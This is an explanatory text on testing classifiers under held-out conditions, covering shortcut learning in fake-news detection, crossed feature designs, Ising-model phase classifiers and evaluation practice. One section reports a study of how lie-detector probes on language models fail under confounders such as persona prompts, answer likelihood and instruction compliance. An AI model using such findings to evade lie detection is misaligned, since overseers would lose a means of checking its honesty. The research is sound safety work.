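Ablation works only on features that a researcher has thought of removing, but a test under new conditions can expose a shortcut that nobody has identified. Suppose that every complaint in a company's archive arrived through a web form and every thank-you note came by post. If the archive is split at random, a classifier that recognises the layout of the form scores perfectly on both the training set and the test set. More data and more random splits would give the same result, because the shortcut holds throughout the archive. Testing on complaints sent by post would expose it. Those complaints are a held-out condition, a whole setting that is absent from training and used only for testing.

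Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, compared several ways of splitting a widely used collection of real and fake news into training and test sets. All the real articles came from Reuters and the fake ones came from other publishers, so house style predicts the label. Verma first removed duplicates, topic labels and mentions of Reuters. The main measure was F1, which combines the share of fake articles caught with the share of flagged articles that are fake, and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

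The best linear classifier had an F1 of 0.991 on a random split and 0.807 on topics absent from training. Most of this drop came from the different mix of articles, since 46% of the random test set was fake but only 12% of the new-topic set. With the proportions matched, F1 on new topics was 0.943. The rest of the drop came from higher error rates, as the classifier missed 5.0% of fake articles instead of 1.2% and wrongly flagged 5.5% of real ones instead of 0.6%. DistilBERT, a pretrained language model with 66 million parameters, did better than the linear classifier on the random split (0.999) but much worse on new topics (0.689 with matched proportions).

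Performance barely dropped on a split by date, because the publishers' styles hardly changed over the period. Even in the new-topic test, the classifiers could still use much of the shortcut, since the real articles also came from Reuters. Verma therefore tested them on LIAR, a separate collection of political statements, and none had an AUROC above 0.57. This is consistent with a reliance on house style, but the statements average 18 words and the news articles 415, so the difference in length may also have contributed.

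### Reversing and crossing features

In the two-feature classifier, the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and a class 1 example has the values 3 and 1. Its margin is 4.5 + 0.5 = 5. Suppose the large feature has the opposite sign in a new condition, so class 1 examples are −3 and 1. The margin becomes −4.5 + 0.5 = −4. The same happens in class 0, so accuracy falls from 100% to 0%.

Setting the large feature to zero had left accuracy at 100%, and shuffling it had lowered accuracy only to 50%. Reversing the feature gives every example a value from the opposite class, so it shows which feature the classifier follows when the two features disagree.

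The crossed design applies this idea to features that can't simply be multiplied by −1. Two features with two values each make a grid of four cells. The classifier trains on the two cells where the features match and is tested on the other two.

| | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Training, class 1 | Test |
| Prose | Test | Training, class 0 |

Whether a text is code and whether it is in Spanish both predict the training labels perfectly. If the classifier learned to recognise code, it will assign English code to class 1 and Spanish prose to class 0. If it learned to recognise Spanish, it will do the reverse. The test needs both kinds of text, because a classifier that always outputs class 1 would look like a code detector if tested only on English code and like a Spanish detector if tested only on Spanish prose.

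Real shortcuts often have exceptions, so some researchers use a graded version of this test. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses three test sets built from the same 582 biographies, with 291 in each class. The shortcut agrees with the label in 276 of the 291 biographies per class in the matched set and in only 15 in the reversed set. In the balanced set, it is independent of the label. A classifier that used only the shortcut would score 95% on the matched set, 50% on the balanced set and 5% on the reversed set. The shortcut is equally common in all three sets, so its frequency can't explain a difference between the scores. Some combinations of class and shortcut had too few original biographies, so the researchers added edited ones, which could introduce small artefacts. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical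 Imaging* (2026) uses similar original, balanced and inverted test sets for medical images, on the reasoning that a classifier free of the shortcut should perform equally well on all three.

### Which feature wins

Researchers have applied the crossed design to 37 yes-or-no features of text, including language, the presence of code, emotional tone, capital letters and false claims. A language model wrote short passages with every combination of two features, and a second model checked them. For each of the 663 usable pairs of features, the researchers trained classifiers on both diagonals of the grid, for example on Spanish code against English prose and then on English code against Spanish prose.

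They compared linear probes on the activations of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with versions of the same model whose weights they had fine-tuned for the task. Their measure, D, is the average log-odds in favour of feature A over feature B in the two test cells. Log-odds are the score before squashing, so D is positive if the classifier follows A and negative if it follows B. A single number per feature, its strength s, was enough to predict most results:

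D ≈ s_A − s_B.

The researchers tested this by fitting the strengths without one pair and then predicting that pair's winner. The formula was right for 96.5% of pairs with probes and 92.4% with fine-tuned models. Language and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features, while false claims, harmful advice and flattery of the user were among the weakest. One model, trained on emotional false passages and unemotional true ones, classified an unemotional passage as "not emotional" with high confidence, although every sentence in it was false.

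For probes, a short calculation explains why one number is enough. Suppose feature A shifts a passage's activations by a vector a in one direction or the other, and feature B shifts them by b. The training classes are centred on a + b and −a − b, so a simple probe points along a + b. A test passage with A's class 1 value and B's class 0 value lies at a − b, and its score is

(a + b)·(a − b) = |a|² − |b|².

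When the features point to different classes, the output matches the one that shifts the activations more. In the two-feature classifier, the weights are half of (3, 1), so the margin is (9 − 1)/2 = 4 in favour of the large feature.

Fine-tuned models followed this rule less closely, because training can change the activations. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved a fine-tuned model towards that feature but barely moved a probe. Making the losing feature more intense, for example by making every sentence false, shifted fine-tuned models by 3.7 units of log-odds on average and probes by 0.22. Only one of the 663 probe results switched from one feature to the other.

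There were several exceptions:

- The choice of diagonal sometimes changed the winner. A model fine-tuned on confident, happy text against hedged, sad text learned mood, but one fine-tuned on confident, sad text against hedged, happy text learned confidence.
- When two features had similar strengths, about 40% of fine-tuning runs gave the same label to nearly every input and so learned neither.
- With six correlated features instead of two, the agreement between probes and fine-tuned models partly broke down.

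Adding a third cell to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature, made classifiers handle the fourth cell correctly in 69% of feature pairs. This generally failed when the two features differed in strength by more than about 12.7, and the failures mostly involved features such as false claims.

The researcher behind these experiments left most of the execution to AI tools and did not review the code in detail. They thought the overall picture was about 80% likely to be right, but that at least one conclusion was probably wrong. The finding that "lying" is a weak feature also comes from passages that contain false claims, and a model that knowingly gives a false answer might produce a stronger signal.

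### A stress test of lie detectors

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested probes on false answers that language models had written themselves. They gave three models, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, 15 "anti-factual" personas. Five were present-day (such as a conspiracy theorist), five fictional (such as a British wizard) and five historical (such as a medieval physician). Each model answered 1,486 questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once in a persona whose beliefs contradict the facts. The conspiracy theorist, for example, asserts that the 1969 Moon landing was filmed on a set. One of the researchers checked the labels of all 8,916 answers by hand.

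The study counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as an assistant, even if the persona would believe it. This definition reflects a choice about what a detector should do. A probe that follows the persona's beliefs fails this test but could suit a different purpose.

In the original data, the system prompt, which sets the model's role, reveals the label because true answers always follow the assistant prompt and false ones always follow a persona prompt. A second version puts both answers after the same persona prompt, so the prompt no longer predicts the label. The true answer is now less likely than the false one and goes against the prompt.

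Three further datasets each set truth against one suspected confounder:

- **Likelihood.** Earlier turns in the conversation reward false answers, so the model finds the false answer to the next question more likely than the true one.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but leaves open whether the character will say so.
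- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for a sum in square brackets. The true answer to 7 + 6 appears in round brackets, as (13), and a false answer appears in the requested form, as [11].

The table gives AUROCs for Llama, with true answers as the positive class. It describes each earlier probe by its training data.

| Training data | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
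|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
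| The follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Yes or no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| Yes or no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most earlier probes scored well with the original prompts. When both answers followed the same persona prompt, the "Did you lie?" probe's score fell from 0.901 to 0.328. In a control, both answers followed the assistant prompt, so one answer was again paired with a prompt it didn't fit, but the same probe scored 0.991. This suggests that the unusual pairing did not cause the drop.

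The scores far below 0.5 are more informative than scores near 0.5. An AUROC of 0.032 on the compliance set means that the probe ranked the false answer higher in about 97% of pairs, so its score must depend strongly on something inversely related to truth in that set. Likelihood alone cannot explain this for every probe, because the "Did you lie?" probe and the chat-format probe both scored 1.000 on the likelihood set. Obedience to the instruction is the obvious candidate explanation. But a correct sum in the wrong brackets is also a wrong response to the request, so these probes may respond to whether an answer is correct in a broad sense that includes both truth and format.

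The training data for the new probe includes simple statements, both affirmative and negated, about the locations of cities, Spanish vocabulary and chemical symbols. The researchers added questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, such as "always answer with No" before a question whose answer is yes. They included both answers to each question and labelled them by factual correctness, so the true answer always broke the instruction. They then trained a logistic regression on the model's activations at the end of each answer.

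These added questions seem to account for the robustness. A version without them scored 0.105 on the compliance set, and a version with them scored 1.000, even without the chemical symbols. The probe's perfect scores on the confounder sets are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers built the training data to separate truth from compliance and likelihood. The personas are a better test because they do not appear in training. But the researchers designed the probe after studying how earlier probes failed, so the persona data were not entirely independent of the design.

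The explanation does not fully account for the Gemma results. Several earlier probes did well on the compliance set with these models, including the one trained on honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt, which scored 0.989 on Gemma 3. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three confounder sets but only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt, so there must be at least one other confounder. The new probe's average never fell below 0.900 in either persona test, but it scored only 0.693 for the British wizard on Gemma 3 when both answers had the same prompt.

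### Withholding the critical region

The natural condition to hold out when testing a claim about a threshold is the range of the control parameter around the supposed transition. If a classifier is trained only on clearly cold and clearly hot magnets, its labels don't show where the change occurs between them. However, Ni and colleagues found that the classifier's estimate of the transition can follow the middle of the held-out range, so researchers should either centre that range away from the supposed transition or repeat the test with several ranges.

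The most extreme version trains only at zero and infinite temperature, which have no midpoint on the temperature scale. *Deep learning of phase transitions with minimal examples* compares this with ordinary training on the Ising model. One convolutional network learned from grids at 20 temperatures between 1.79 and 3.13, ten on each side of the transition. Another, with the same architecture, learned from perfectly aligned grids and random grids with exactly half the spins up, neither of which requires simulation. The researchers found the temperature at which each network's output fluctuated most on grids at least 128 sites wide, then extrapolated that temperature to infinite grid size.

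| Quantity | Exact value | 20 temperatures | Zero and infinite temperature only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical temperature T_c | 2.2692 | 2.2683 ± 0.0006 | 2.2664 ± 0.0029 |
| Exponent ν | 1 | 1.02 ± 0.04 | 1.21 ± 0.12 |
| Ratio γ/ν | 1.75 | 1.79 ± 0.07 | 1.92 ± 0.13 |

The network trained at the extremes still located the transition to within about 0.1%, which is good evidence that the answer did not come from the labels. But the error bar on T_c was nearly five times as large, and the scaling formula fitted poorly. At L = 256, the network's average output only just exceeded 0.6 at a temperature of 2.25, where the grid should count as ordered. The network also gave the same transition temperature, within error, for three different grid sizes, although the estimate should keep shifting towards T_c as the grid grows.

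The ratio γ/ν was affected most. A fit to all grid sizes gave 2.07 ± 0.02, which is incompatible with the theoretical value of 1.75. The value in the table is an average over fits that leave out different numbers of small grids, and it agrees with theory partly because its uncertainty is much larger. A network whose outputs are nearly all 0 or 1 would give a ratio of 2 for any two-dimensional system, so a value near 2 provides little information about the magnet.

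The researchers suggest that a network trained without intermediate examples is less sensitive to small changes in magnetization near the transition. But the network they tested was also trained at a tenth as many temperatures, using an architecture optimised for 20 temperatures, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these differences.

The network's good estimate of T_c is somewhat surprising, because Arnold and Schäfer's optimal classifier was also trained near the extremes, and its estimate moved towards zero temperature. The network must have learned a rougher rule than the optimal classifier. Training at the extremes therefore keeps the labels from influencing the threshold, but makes the threshold depend more on the architecture and training procedure.

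### From the Ising model to other systems

*Minimalist Neural Networks training for Phase Classification in Diluted Ising Models* (Garcia Pavioni, Arlego and Lamas, 2023) also used artificial training patterns. Its network had one hidden layer and learned to recognise aligned spins, chessboards, stripes and random grids. On simulated Ising magnets, the network's outputs for the aligned and random classes crossed at a temperature of 2.325 on a square lattice and 1.567 on a hexagonal one. Both estimates of the transition temperature are 2% to 3% too high, but each comes from a single grid size without extrapolation.

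The researchers then removed spins at random, a change absent from the network's training data. Below a critical density of spins, the magnet cannot order at any temperature. On the square lattice, the network's crossing disappeared once the density fell to 0.61, and a fit to the crossings at higher densities gave a critical density of 0.601, compared with the accepted 0.593. The fit assumes a formula from earlier theory for how the transition temperature falls as spins are removed, so the estimate does not come from the network alone. On the hexagonal lattice, the estimate was 0.703, compared with the accepted 0.696.

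Bachtis, Aarts and Lucini (2020), in *Mapping distinct phase transitions to a neural network*, changed the kind of variable, whereas the square-to-triangular transfer described earlier changed only the lattice. They trained a convolutional network on the Ising model, leaving out temperatures between about 2.13 and 2.44, and applied it to Potts models, in which each site has one of q states and neighbours prefer to match. The transition is continuous for q = 3 and 4 but first-order for q = 5, 6 and 7. On grids 128 sites wide, the network's output changed close to the exact critical point in all five cases, although the training labels contained none of these critical points.

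Bachtis and colleagues finally applied their Ising-trained network to φ⁴ theory, where each site has a continuous value instead of a state from a fixed list. The network's output indicated a change from order to disorder as they varied a mass parameter. Because the two systems could differ in important ways, they treated this result only as a rough indication. They used it to label φ⁴ configurations with mass parameters outside the range from −1.00 to −0.90, then trained a second network on those configurations.

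The second network gave a critical value of −0.9523 ± 0.0005, consistent with conventional calculations. This value is close to the middle of the gap, so it would be weak evidence on its own, but two other results strengthen the case. The estimates moved steadily with grid size, from −0.9499 at L = 200 to −0.9512 at L = 440, and γ/ν was 1.78 ± 0.07, in line with the Ising value that theory predicts for this transition. The estimate of ν, 0.99 ± 0.34, was too uncertain to add much.

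These transfers show that the Ising-trained network responds to a kind of order that the systems share. Activations in one of its later layers also peaked in the same places for ordered configurations of different systems. These results do not identify the feature, because several measures of order change together at these transitions. A visible change in the output also does not guarantee an accurate threshold. For the cubic lattice, Kim and Kim's estimates converged smoothly to the wrong temperature.

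### What a failure or a success shows

A failure under a held-out condition shows that the learned rule does not work well enough there, but it identifies the cause only if the condition changes just one thing. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) describes a set of children's chest X-rays whose official test images differ from the training images. To measure the difference, the researchers trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart. Its AUROC was 0.697 overall and 0.898 for healthy children, compared with 0.542 when they applied the same check to their own training and validation sets. The published records do not contain enough information to explain the shift, so a diagnostic model that did badly on the official test could have failed because it relied on a shortcut or because the images were unfamiliar.

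The crossed design avoids much of this ambiguity because every feature value in the test cells also appears in training, and only the combination is new. Accuracy near 0% then suggests that the classifier uses the competing feature, or something that always accompanies it. Accuracy near 50% could have several causes.

If a classifier succeeds on the new condition, it does not need whatever that condition removed or reversed. It may still rely on a shortcut present in both conditions, as with the news articles split by date, or on a different shortcut that the test did not reverse, as with the "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4.

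A success on a held-out condition also loses value if the researcher used that condition to make decisions, such as which layer of a language model to probe. Choosing the layer on data from the training conditions avoids this. Verma likewise fixed the rule for selecting a model before looking at any test set. Gains in the training condition don't reliably predict gains in other conditions. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, kept the main settings of their spam probes fixed, trained them on e-mails and tested them on both e-mails and text messages. With at most ten examples of spam, adding many harmless e-mails to the training data raised the AUROC of the best probes by 0.045 on new e-mails but by only 0.012 on text messages.

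### How many conditions and seeds

Testing a thousand examples from one new condition measures performance there precisely but gives little evidence about performance in other conditions. If a detector fails in one condition out of five, a test on three randomly chosen conditions would miss the problem 51% of the time, and a test on ten would miss it 11% of the time. Test conditions are rarely a random sample, so the true chances of missing the problem are probably higher.

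When data come from several sources, each source can serve as the held-out condition in turn. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this with probes that detect malicious prompts, using 18 datasets. Eleven of them contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe could label their prompts correctly by recognising the dataset. On Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation, which mixes the datasets, and 0.912 when each dataset was held out. Across six datasets with official test sets, the loss in accuracy ranged from 1 to 25 percentage points, so results for each condition should accompany the average. The pooled AUROC compares scores from different probes, so some of the AUROC drop could come from differences in their scales.

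Variety matters as much as number. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) derives how many training conditions one method needs to identify all the shortcut directions in an idealised dataset. With d such directions and k classes, the number is

d/k, rounded up, plus 1.

Six shortcut directions and two classes therefore require four conditions. The formula assumes that the conditions differ in enough independent ways. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) explains that each shortcut direction has to show up in some difference between conditions. Ten news collections with the same house styles would not qualify. Fewer conditions can be enough if the shortcuts vary in a simpler, known pattern.

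Each condition also needs several training runs. If 30% of runs learn the shortcut, there is a 17% chance that none of five runs will learn it, and a 3% chance that none of ten will. Tyagi and Heimersheim used five or ten random seeds, depending on the model. This is a reasonable minimum for probes, but more may be needed where runs split into distinct groups, as in Zhao and colleagues' addition task. Reporting every run is better than reporting the mean, because an average accuracy of 50% could mean that half the runs follow each feature.

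Researchers should write down what counts as failure before running the test. For a detector, failure might mean an AUROC below 0.8 in any condition, provided each condition has enough examples to estimate it precisely. With 100 examples of each class, an AUROC of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.03, so a score of 0.78 would not show whether the true value is below 0.8. In a crossed design, the rule should apply to each mismatched cell separately. For a threshold, failure could mean that the estimate moves outside its error bars when the withheld gap moves, or that it disagrees with a quantity measured directly on the system.
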